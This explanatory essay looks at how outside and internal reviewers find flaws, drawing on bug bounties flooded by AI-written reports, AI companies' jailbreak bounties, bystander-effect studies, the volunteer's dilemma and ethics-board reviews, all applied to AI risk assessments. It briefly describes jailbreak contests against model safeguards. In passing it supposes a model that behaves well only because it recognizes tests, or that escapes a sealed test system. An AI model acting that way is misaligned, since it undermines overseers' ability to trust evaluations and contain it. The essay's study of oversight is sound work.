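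*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out that a report's value depends partly on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own experts did. Counting flaws therefore doesn't show how much they matter. Similarly, an employee's comment on a risk assessment is most useful if the committee would have missed the problem.

Larger rewards can direct attention to the flaws that matter most. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues studied the 957 vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported to Google's program in 2023 and 2024. They estimate that doubling the average payment brings in only about 20 percent more vulnerabilities overall. But researchers found 20 flaws in the most sensitive systems in the six months after the increase, compared with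 six in the 18 months before it. Some of these researchers were veterans of the program who had switched to more valuable targets, and others belonged to a small group of very productive newcomers. The numbers are small, and Google launched a separate program for its cloud products that October, which may explain part of the rise.

### New people or more effort

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) tested Raymond's law on 35 public programs at HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organizations. The number of flaws found scaled as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many flaws.

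Individual researchers soon ran out of flaws they could find. Within one program, the chance of making a *k*th find fell in proportion to *k* to the power −1.85, which makes a tenth find about 70 times less likely than a first. Rewards rose for later finds, but not enough to make up for the falling odds, so researchers did better by moving to another program. Maillart and colleagues think that each person has a particular mix of skills and habits of thought, finds the flaws that mix can reveal, and then gets stuck. They advise programs to focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well. A safety committee that repeatedly reviews the same system may have a similar problem.

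The study probably overstates how much extra people add. It used records of rewards, which leave out anyone who searched and found nothing, and programs with more flaws may attract more researchers. In the experiment at Lucent, by contrast, four code reviewers found no more defects than two. The results may differ because the Lucent reviewers all read the same code, while bounty hunters choose where to look.

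Interest in a program also fades. Discoveries peaked within weeks of a typical launch and then declined, and after 32 weeks the rate was about a quarter of the first week's. Each new program on the platform drew researchers away from older ones. An AI company that paid for comments on its risk assessments should expect fewer of them as interest faded.

### When reports become cheap to write

A bug report is worth submitting if the reward, multiplied by the chance of getting it, is more than the cost of writing the report. Suppose the reward is $1,000. If a report takes $200 worth of time to write, only reports with more than a 20 percent chance of earning the reward are worth submitting. If an AI model cuts that cost to $5, even a report with a 1 percent chance is worth submitting, but the company still has to check it, which takes as much work as before.

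The curl project maintains a free tool that many programs use to transfer data. Its founder, Stenberg (2025), wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that the project's bug bounty had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities since 2019. But by July 2025, about 20 percent of that year's reports were AI-written junk and only about 5 percent described genuine vulnerabilities. The developers received two reports a week, so they were getting about one genuine vulnerability every ten weeks.

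Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, that worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

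The reports then got much better. By April, the junk had gone and 15 to 16 percent of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same as in 2024 (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Ending the payments may have driven off people who invented problems. Better AI models probably helped too, since developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

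The number of reports had doubled since 2025, even though nobody was being paid for them. By October, all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI, and in *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) called them typically accurate. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that about ten arrived every day during one stretch that month. He spent most of a week sorting them.

The project responded by opening up its review. Since 26 October, people have had to post reports of low or medium severity publicly, where anyone can help assess them, while the most serious reports stay private. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the change as a survival strategy for overloaded maintainers. The private group could assess severity well enough but had too few people. An AI company whose committee had too many comments to read could likewise open up the review of those that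 reveal nothing dangerous.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl's maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports their verdicts:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the AI's 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but the AI was poor at judging which problems threatened security. The one report that was completely wrong proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it described. Nearly two weeks after the reports arrived, the developers still hadn't fixed eleven of the bugs. Finding flaws has become easy for a project like this, but there are too few people who can judge and fix them.

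Other programs have struggled. In April, Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reported that HackerOne had paused submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private program in July, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). In October Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027. Google's experience was worse than curl's. It said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, according to Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Google was offering up to $31,337 for a flaw while curl paid nothing, so rewards may still attract bad reports even now that AI can write good ones. Google and curl may also have different standards for a valid report.

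### AI companies' bounties for safeguard failures

AI companies also pay outsiders to break the safeguards on their models. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get a protected model to answer all ten forbidden questions in a set. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months, and none succeeded. However, the safeguards also blocked many harmless questions. Anthropic put a less restrictive version online for a week in February 2025, and 339 people took part. Four got through all eight levels of the test, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

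In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It has since launched a bounty for abuse and safety risks, according to SecurityWeek. Google's AI bounty, by contrast, excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, SecurityWeek reports, because the company doesn't think rewards are the right way to deal with problems in a model's output. Google still encourages people to report these problems. It had paid more than $430,000 for vulnerabilities in AI products before launching the program.

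Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the questions for their contests in advance, which made success fairly easy to recognize. Writing rules for a bounty on misaligned behavior in general would be much harder.

Anthropic wants its own staff to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programs combined. Its Responsible Scaling Policy lists red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own safeguards) that meets this standard among the protections planned for models that could automate research, and the company plans to give the status of this work in its Risk Reports. A fair comparison would have both groups attack the same model for the same length of time and would count the jailbreaks that only one group found. If outsiders kept finding some that the staff had missed, the bounty would still be worth running even after the staff had become better overall.

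### Paying employees to find errors in risk assessments

An AI company could offer its employees a similar reward for finding errors in its risk assessments. In the earlier example, only ten people read an assessment, and each reported half of the flaws they saw. If a reward attracted ten more readers and got all twenty to report every flaw they saw, the chance of a report would rise from 22 to 64 percent.

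The computer scientist Donald Knuth has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years, and the first person to find an error in certain books traditionally earns $2.56, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026). Readers seem to have taken part more for the recognition than the money. But in November 2026 he stopped looking at new reports because AI had let readers submit them faster than he could read them. Knuth adds in *Moratorium* (2026) that the vast majority of recent reports repeated errors others had already submitted. He insists on checking everything himself, and won't look at new reports on a book until he has posted an updated list of its known errors.

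A company would first have to define an error. It could pay for reports of any false claim or missing fact whose correction would change a safeguard, a risk estimate or the decision. The engineer's comment about her package server would qualify, but a colleague's view that the remaining risk is too high would not, because that is a judgement. A harder case is the suspicion that a model behaved well only because it recognized the tests. This could be the most serious error in the assessment, but if the company pays only for errors that people can prove, employees will look for misconfigured servers instead. The company could partly correct this by also paying for good proposals for experiments to test such suspicions.

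Someone also has to judge the reports. The people who wrote the assessment have a reason to reject them, and so does the project lead, who wants to start on time. Internal auditors would be better judges, provided they could ask specialists for help and employees could appeal their decisions.

Employees could game the rewards in several ways. An author could leave in an error for a friend to find and split the money with him. Excluding everyone who worked on the project would make this harder, but it would also exclude some of the people who know most about it. Someone who notices a mistake in a draft might keep quiet until the bounty opens, so the reward should be at least as large for early reports. People might also divide one flaw into several reports, which the company could prevent by paying once for each underlying problem.

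AI-written reports would be a bigger problem. If 3,000 employees give the assessment to the same few AI models, many will submit the same points. The company could run those models itself, post the results, and pay only for errors that aren't already listed. That would reward employees for knowledge the models lack. The company could also limit how many reports each person may have open at once, as curl does with proposed code changes, where the limit is two. Fining people for invalid reports would reduce the volume too, but it might deter an engineer who was only fairly sure how her server worked.

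A reward won't help much if an employee believes she could lose her job for criticizing the assessment. The company could pay through an outside platform that hides her name, but if she is the only person who maintains the package server, her colleagues will know who sent a report about it.

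## Whether anyone acts on a problem that everyone can see

An employee who notices a flaw in a risk assessment may keep quiet even if nobody would punish her for reporting it. If hundreds of colleagues have read the same page, she can easily assume that one of them has already spoken up. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, in which each person is less likely to help when others are present. They have studied it since the 1960s, often by staging emergencies.

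The effect has several causes, and each would keep the engineer quiet about her package server for a different reason. With diffusion of responsibility, she knows that the server offers a way out of the sealed test system, but she leaves the problem to the network team because she assumes they know about it too. She might also be unsure whether the problem is serious and conclude that it isn't because nobody has commented. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, part of a psychology course, calls this mistake pluralistic ignorance. It can affect a whole group if everyone is waiting to see how everyone else reacts. Or she might be fairly sure of her point but afraid of looking foolish in front of 3,000 people if she has misread the diagram.

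A remedy for one of these causes can make another worse. If the company shows all comments as they arrive, the engineer can see that the network team hasn't reported the problem, so she has less reason to leave it to them. But an empty comment page also makes the assessment look sound. If the company hides comments until the deadline, she can't mistake her colleagues' silence for approval, but she can assume that someone else has reported the problem. Letting her ask the assessment's author a question privately would help with embarrassment but do little about the other two causes.

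### A seizure over the intercom

The research began after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The New York Times reported that at least 38 people had witnessed the attack and none had intervened. Later researchers found no evidence that so many people had witnessed it and done nothing, but by then the story had led two psychologists to test how the number of witnesses affects each one's behaviour.

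In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had each student discuss college life over an intercom from a separate room. The other voices were recordings. One recorded participant mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he stammered, begged for help, choked and fell silent. The researchers varied how many other people the student thought were listening, and timed how long the student took to go for help.

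| People the student thought could hear, including herself | Reported before the victim was cut off | Average time to respond | Calculated chance that at least one person in a real group would have reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Every student who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62 percent of those who thought four others were listening. No student reported it for the first time after three minutes had passed.

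The students couldn't see or hear anyone else's reactions, so they can't have taken other people's calm as a sign that all was well. They worried about making fools of themselves by overreacting, but so did the students who thought they were alone. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore the most likely reason that group size mattered. Darley and Latané describe it as a mixture of sharing the duty to help, sharing the blame for not helping, and assuming that somebody else was already helping.

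Those who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding what to do. The students who believed others were listening also said this hadn't affected what they did, although the results show that it had. An AI company therefore shouldn't rely much on a survey that asks employees whether they would report a flaw their colleagues also knew about.

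The last column of the table applies the usual formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to the share of students who reported in each condition. If the members of a real group had acted independently, one, two or five listeners would have been almost equally likely to get the victim help before he was cut off, because the extra people would have made up for each person's reluctance. But the larger group would have been slower. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had reported the seizure, while nobody who believed there were five listeners had done so.

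The experiment was small, with 13 students in the first condition, 26 in the second and 13 in the third. But many later experiments have found the same effect on individuals.

### Clear danger

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of decades of these experiments. It confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, but found that the effect shrinks when the situation is clearly dangerous. One likely reason is that people recognize a dangerous emergency as real more quickly.

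In an earlier experiment led by Fischer, participants saw a man start to become violent towards a woman. According to The Psychologist, when the man was small and skinny, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6 percent of those with another person. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 percent.

A flaw in a risk assessment rarely looks like an emergency, because it is usually one sentence in a long document, about harm that may never happen. An author can make the danger clearer by explaining why a claim matters. If the author writes only that the test system has no internet access, the engineer may dismiss her package server as a technicality. If the author adds that a model with internet access could attack other companies' computers, she has a better reason to interrupt her work.

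### Street fights on camera

Most of these experiments measured whether a given person helped. For the victim of an attack, or a company with a flaw in its risk assessment, it matters more whether anyone acts. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined this directly in security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. The conflicts ranged from heated arguments to serious violence, and on average about 16 bystanders were present.

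At least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict or help the victim in 91 percent of the cases. An average of 3.8 people intervened per conflict, a little under a quarter of those present. Help was also more likely when more people were there, and the odds were about 10 percent higher for each additional bystander. At that rate, if the chance of help in some conflict were 80 percent, it would be about 91 percent with ten more bystanders.

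Philpot and colleagues counted calming gestures and consoling the victim as help, so 91 percent is easier to reach than it may sound. Earlier studies based on police files found that bystanders intervened in 11 to 74 percent of cases, though such files often leave out what bystanders did. The footage also can't prove that larger crowds cause more help, since crowded streets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Nor can it show how much each person held back, because it doesn't show how the same people behave alone.

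A larger group can make help more likely even when each member is less likely to act. In the seizure experiment, 85 percent of lone listeners reported in time. Five independent listeners would match that rate if each had a 32 percent chance of reporting, and the actual rate for students in the larger group was 31 percent. Had it been 40 percent, the group would have got help 92 percent of the time, with each member less than half as likely to act as a lone listener.

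By the same calculation, 300 employees need only a 0.21 percent chance each of noticing and reporting a flaw to match six well-chosen reviewers with a 10 percent chance each. If the employees started out as capable as the reviewers, diffusion of responsibility would have to cut each person's chance almost fiftyfold before the larger group did worse. Most employees would be less capable, so the real margin is smaller. It is smaller still if they all stay silent for the same reason, such as believing that the network team checks for such flaws, because then their chances aren't independent.

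Intervening in a street fight is also easier than acting on a problem in a risk assessment. Everyone present can see the fight, and making a calming gesture takes no expertise. Any of the 300 employees would have to read the right page of the assessment before they could decide whether to act.

### Open secrets at work

Organizational researchers call it voice when employees raise problems with people who can act on them. In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) tested whether employees speak up less when their colleagues know about the same problem. They first surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, according to Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019). They then ran a laboratory experiment in which 163 students worked in a hierarchy, and asked 440 working adults in the United States to respond to a workplace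 scenario.

In all three studies, people were less willing to tell those in charge about a problem if they thought others knew about it too. This held even after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. Protecting employees from retaliation is therefore unlikely to be enough to get problems reported, because an engineer who feels safe may still leave the reporting to somebody else.

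Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest when an employee's colleagues get on well with their managers, since any of those colleagues could easily pass on the problem, and their results supported this. At an AI company, the engineer may assume that the safety researchers, who talk to executives every week, have already mentioned the package server. Respected safety staff with good access to the leadership could therefore make everyone else less likely to speak up. The question of whether someone else has already reported a problem arises whenever several people notice a warning sign, as some OpenAI staff did in 2026.

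These studies share a weakness with the older experiments, because they measured each person's willingness to speak rather than the chance that someone would. Management may be more likely to hear about a problem when ten people know about it than when only one does, even if each of the ten is half as willing to raise it. The scenario study also relied on people's predictions about themselves, and the students in the seizure experiment couldn't tell what had influenced them even afterwards.

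Speaking up can also encourage others. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* combined an experiment with a study that followed employees' experiences as they worked, and found that employees who saw a coworker speak up felt inspired and tended to speak up themselves. An AI company might therefore get more comments on an assessment if a few respected employees posted theirs on the first day, particularly if they asked questions or admitted being unsure.

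### Giving the problem to one person

Programmers at Meta can ask a whole team, rather than a particular person, to review a code change. This is convenient when they don't know who is best placed to review it, but everyone on the team may assume that someone else will. Meta has tested a simple remedy for this problem.

Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, ran an experiment with 12,500 authors who sent code changes to teams for review. For half of them, Meta's software also assigned the review to one person, picked at random from the three reviewers it rated most suitable. The other half were a control group. The assignments cut the time changes spent waiting for or under review by 11.6 percent. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before, so they don't seem to have rushed. One developer worried that the assignments would take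 time away from other reviews, but the experiment showed no sign of delays to changes that already had a named reviewer. Meta then adopted the system for every change sent only to a team.

Because the authors who got a named reviewer were picked at random, the experiment is strong evidence that naming someone speeds up a response. It didn't measure whether named reviewers find more faults. Naming a reviewer might matter more for a risk assessment than for code. At Meta, a code change can't go into use until at least one reviewer accepts it, so its author has a reason to keep asking. Someone who writes a risk assessment may have no such reason, so without a named reviewer, its claims might never be checked.

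Meta's remedy also still let the rest of the team review the change. An AI company could likewise ask the engineer by name whether her server can reach the internet, while letting everyone else read and question the claim.

However, the reviewer needs relevant experience. In another of Meta's experiments, with 28,000 authors, the software moved reviewers with lighter workloads to the top of its list of suggestions. When the first person listed had little relevant experience, authors looked further down the list, and the share of changes for which they picked the first name fell from about 30 to 20 percent. If an AI company assigned claims to whoever had time, it could get a prompt reply from someone who had never worked on the server.

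### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled diffusion of responsibility as a mathematical game. Applied to a risk assessment, the game has *n* employees who have all noticed the same flaw. If at least one reports it, the company avoids an accident and each employee gains *b*. Anyone who reports it also loses *c*, which is less than *b*. They all decide at the same time, without talking to each other.

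Each of them would most like somebody else to report the flaw, but would rather do it herself than have nobody do it. To predict what they will do, game theorists look for an equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing her behaviour while the others keep to theirs. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, sets out the calculation for the case in which everyone behaves alike:

1. An employee who speaks up gets *b* − *c* for certain.
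2. If each of the others stays silent with probability *q*, they all stay silent with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹. An employee who stays silent therefore gets *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹) on average.
3. If speaking up paid better, everyone would do it, and then each of them would prefer to leave it to the rest. If silence paid better, nobody would speak, and then each would prefer to do so. In equilibrium the two must pay the same, which means that *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*.
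4. Each employee therefore stays silent with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and all *n* of them stay silent with probability (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

The table gives the results for a cost that is 20 percent of the benefit and for one that is 2 percent.

| Employees who have noticed the flaw | Chance that each speaks up, at a cost of 20% | Chance that nobody does, at a cost of 20% | Chance that nobody does, at a cost of 2% |
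|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 0.8% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 20% | 2% |

In this model, someone who knew that she alone had noticed the flaw would always report it, since *b* is greater than *c*. As the group grows, each person becomes less willing to report, and this drop is large enough to raise the chance that nobody does. Most of that increase comes from the first few people. The chance is already 13 percent with five people and never rises above *c*/*b* however many join, so a small committee has much of the same problem.

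The burden of speaking up affects the chance of silence more than the number of people who have noticed the flaw. If 200 employees have noticed it, reducing that number to five lowers the chance that nobody speaks up from 20 to 13 percent, while keeping all 200 and reducing the burden to a tenth lowers it to 2 percent.

Limiting the number of readers looks even worse when someone still has to find the flaw, because *n* counts only the readers who have noticed it. Suppose each of 200 readers has a 5 percent chance of noticing the flaw, and ten do. If those ten know about one another, the model gives a 17 percent chance that nobody speaks up. A committee of five, whose members each have the same 5 percent chance of noticing, would miss the flaw 77 percent of the time and so be unable to report it.

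An engineer who reports a flaw has to find the right form and write an explanation, and she risks embarrassment if she is wrong. A company could reduce this burden by putting a comment box beside every claim, accepting a two-line question in place of a formal objection, and letting her comment anonymously. In the model, a reward given only to those who report has the same effect as a lighter burden. If the reward fully offsets the burden, everyone who has noticed the flaw will report it, and the company will have 200 copies of the same comment to read.

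The game also has equilibria in which people behave differently from one another. In the simplest, one particular person always speaks up and the others, knowing this, stay silent, so the flaw is always reported and nobody duplicates the work. But 200 employees can't settle on who that person should be without talking to each other. Naming an owner for each claim solves this, which may be why choosing randomly among three suitable reviewers was enough to speed up reviews at Meta.

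### Where the model goes wrong

People volunteer more often than the model predicts, especially in large groups. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game for money in groups of two to twelve. Each person volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted. But the share of groups without any volunteer fell as groups grew, when the model predicted it would rise. They could explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices. If everyone has a small chance of acting for reasons the model leaves out, a large group is likely to include somebody who does.

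Kopányi-Peuker tested groups of up to about 100 people, with 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia who each made a single decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. For groups of 100 in which volunteering costs €5, the model predicts that fewer than 1 percent of people will volunteer and that about half of these groups will have no volunteer. In the experiment, 21 percent volunteered. All 16 groups with 15 or more members had at least one volunteer. Only groups of three ever lacked one, which happened a third of the time when volunteering cost €5 and 59 percent of the time when it cost €8.

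These results strengthen the case against limiting readers, but they give less support to the idea that cost matters most. Raising the cost from €5 to €8 made people volunteer less in groups of three and had no clear effect in larger groups. However, both costs were at least half the benefit, and the experiment had only one group of about 100 at each cost, so it can't tell us much about what happens when a company makes commenting very easy. Healy and Pate, whose work Kopányi-Peuker reviews, did find that higher costs discouraged volunteering in groups of two and six.

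People may also behave differently at work than in a game played for money. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people hired through a German online job platform to rate internet comments for hate speech. After the first batch, the workers learned that every member of their team would get a €0.90 bonus if at least one of them volunteered to rate another 30 comments. Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, although about 93 percent correctly recalled their team's size.

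Workers who thought that a teammate would probably volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what the model predicts. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that they didn't want to seem selfish. The work also had a purpose, since researchers were going to use the ratings. In a further experiment, the employer told workers that volunteering had no importance beyond the money, and team size did affect how many volunteered. An employee who cares about AI safety has a reason to comment that doesn't depend on how many others could, so she may behave more like the workers in the main experiment.

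If half of a 300-person team volunteers for a job that needs one person, about 149 people waste their time. Employees who can see existing comments can avoid repeating them, but they can also wait for somebody else to go first. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84 percent of the groups found one, and in two-thirds of those cases the volunteer acted only at the last moment. If an AI company gives its staff a week to comment, many comments may arrive near the deadline, so the company should perhaps leave time to read them before the project starts.

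The model also assumes that everyone is certain the flaw is real and that one report will fix it. An employee who suspects that an AI model recognized it was being tested can't be certain of either. Managers might take the suspicion seriously if a second and third person raised it too, so staying silent because a colleague has already commented could be a mistake.

Nobody in these experiments had to contradict a manager. Volunteers gave up a few euros or a few minutes, while an employee who criticizes a risk assessment may fear for her job, as some at OpenAI did after the firings in October. If she fears losing more by speaking up than she would personally gain from having the flaw fixed, she will stay silent even if she knows that nobody else has noticed it. Naming her as the owner of the claim won't help unless the company also makes it safe for her to answer.

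## How well small expert committees review: research ethics boards

A safety committee doesn't have to wait for volunteers, because reading the assessment is its members' job. Outsiders can't easily judge how well members do this job, since AI companies publish little about how their committees reach decisions. Researchers know much more about institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Many boards have independently judged the same proposal, and federal investigators once sent a fake proposal to three boards.

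### How a board works

Congress required the boards in 1974, two years after the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had left men with syphilis untreated for decades in a study at Tuskegee. Federal agencies now oversee about 2,300 of them, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. A typical review has four steps:

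1. The researcher submits a protocol, which is a detailed plan of the study, and the consent form that participants will sign.
2. The board's chair or staff decide how much review the study needs. Some low-risk studies are exempt. Others get expedited review, in which one or more experienced members read the protocol without a meeting. The rest go to the full board.
3. The board approves the study, requires changes or rejects it.
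4. The researcher needs the board's permission to change the design later, and the board reviews some studies again at intervals.

If approval by a small committee works well anywhere, it should work for research ethics boards. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) explains that a board must have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and that none may have a conflict of interest with the project. The board's decisions are binding. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks this independence and authority, because it consists of company leaders and only makes recommendations.

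But the boards consider a narrower set of risks than an AI company's committee does. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, quote a federal rule that boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. If volunteers in an experiment tried to plan a biological weapon with a model's help, a board would consider whether the experiment could hurt the volunteers, but not what somebody might later do with the results.

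### One study, many verdicts

A study that runs at forty hospitals has often needed approval from forty ethics boards, which all read much the same documents. Researchers can therefore compare how different boards judge the same study, which nobody has been able to do with AI companies' committees.

*Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues, 2003) surveyed the 42 centres taking part in a genetic study of cystic fibrosis, and 31 replied. Their boards rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven boards gave it expedited review and 24 gave it full board review. They required between one and four consent forms, and ten didn't require the agreement of the children taking part.

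Lee Green and colleagues reported even wider differences in 2006, after seeking approval for an observational study at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted the study, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve boards asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. The research team spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals over 19 months, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person.

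Small committees weren't reliably fast, either. When 68 hospitals reviewed the same protocol, approval took between one and 303 days, according to *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*. Expedited reviews took a median of 30 days, and full reviews took 25. In Europe, *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* found a median of 114 days for a study of brain injuries, and one British centre waited 535 days. These boards handle many studies at once and send forms back and forth, so an AI company's committee could be much faster.

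Boards reach different verdicts partly because each builds up its own habits. The sociologist Laura Stark observed board meetings for her 2012 book *Behind Closed Doors* and found that members compared new studies with ones their own board had already decided, which she called using local precedents. This made each board more consistent in its own decisions, but not with other boards.

A safety committee could easily do the same. If it once accepted a record of failed connections as proof that a test system had no internet access, it will probably accept one again. Following precedent saves time, but it also makes one oversight the standard for later reviews. Someone who wasn't at the earlier meeting is more likely to ask why the committee accepted that evidence.

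US regulators have responded to the inconsistency by having fewer boards review each study. The National Institutes of Health announced in 2016 that it expected a single board to review each multi-site study it funded, and since 2020 a similar rule has covered most multi-institution research supported by the Department of Health and Human Services. A single board gives every site the same decision, but that decision can still be wrong. If the board underestimates a risk, participants at every site are exposed to it.

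A single board may not be quicker either. In the European study, hospitals waited a median of 138 days for central approval and 50 days for local approval. The comparison is a little unfair to central boards, since some of their approvals covered every hospital in a country. Those nationwide approvals took 98 days.

### What the members discuss

A board's most important job is to judge whether a study's risks are reasonable given its benefits. Charles Lidz and colleagues studied 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of reviews but didn't compare risks and benefits in half of them. In 21 percent of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, the panels didn't address ways to reduce that risk.

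Many of the changes that ethics boards request concern wording. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two studies through 35 boards, which asked for 65 changes to the consent forms, about a third of them for readability, grammar and usage. Microsoft's code reviewers also tended to comment on what was easy to see. Clear wording matters more in a consent form than in code, because participants use the form to decide whether to take the risk. But a board may feel that it has reviewed the study when it has only improved the form.

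The first board to see each of those two studies asked for the most changes, 19 in one case and 15 in the other. No later board asked for more than ten, and four accepted an earlier board's decision without doing their own review. The first boards may have fixed most of the problems. But if later boards also looked less carefully because somebody had already approved the study, several committees in a row provide less protection than one would expect from their number.

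A heavy workload makes careful discussion harder. A report for the National Institutes of Health in the 1990s found that boards with few studies to review discussed each new one for an average of 21 minutes, while the busiest boards spent three minutes. An AI company's committee has an easier job if it reviews a dozen major assessments a year, but not if it has to approve every internal use of every new model.

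### A device that didn't exist

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO's investigators tested the system by inventing a medical device company. They wrote a vague protocol for testing a device that would help women heal after surgery, made up the device's specifications, and forged a medical license for the researcher in charge. The device resembled several of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators then sent the protocol to three independent boards, which review other organizations' research for a fee.

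One board asked for minor edits and approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had cleared the device for sale. Nobody there checked, although the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance.

The other two boards asked such thorough questions that the investigators gave up. One had noticed a mention of earlier animal tests and wanted the results. When Kutz's team called afterwards, an employee of that board described the protocol as "junk". The other board wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and one of its members later told the team that the protocol was the riskiest thing he or she had seen there.

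These two boards had no inside knowledge of the company. They found the problems by asking for the evidence behind the protocol's claims, which any competent committee can do. Finding problems this way is harder when the evidence exists and looks convincing, as it did for the sealed test system.

ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified Coast IRB, in Colorado, as the board that approved the device. Coast stopped reviewing new FDA-regulated studies after the test and later closed. Three boards are too few to show how common such failures are, especially since the investigators had picked boards that asked for less paperwork.

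The test also showed how letting applicants choose their own reviewers can weaken a review. The investigators also set up a fake board with no medical expertise and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. Independent boards earn money from the companies whose research they judge. GAO later found that these boards' share of the drug research in FDA data rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021.

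Suppose each board has an independent one-in-three chance of approving a dangerous study. A company that can try three boards until one approves will succeed 70 percent of the time. If all three must approve, it will succeed only 4 percent of the time. OpenAI's September guidelines follow the stricter rule by letting each of several senior reviewers veto a training run. They will be less effective than the arithmetic suggests if each reviewer relies on the others to have read the documentation properly.

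### Whether participants are safer

In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards. The studies described how boards were organized, how long they took and how much they disagreed, but none evaluated whether the boards protected participants effectively.

Twelve years later GAO found that the two federal agencies in charge hadn't assessed this either. One, the Office for Human Research Protections, aims for only three or four routine inspections a year, while the other, the FDA, averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. Both check whether boards follow the regulations, but a board can follow them all and still approve a study it should have stopped. According to Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB*, there is also no strong evidence that complying with the boards protects participants.

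It is hard to measure how well ethics boards prevent harm, mainly because nobody learns whether a rejected study would have hurt anyone. A board that stops dangerous studies can therefore have the same clean safety record as one that stops harmless ones. Researchers also can't easily compare reviewed studies with similar unreviewed ones, because the law requires review for most of the studies they would want to compare. When a study harms someone, a careless doctor may be at fault rather than the board.

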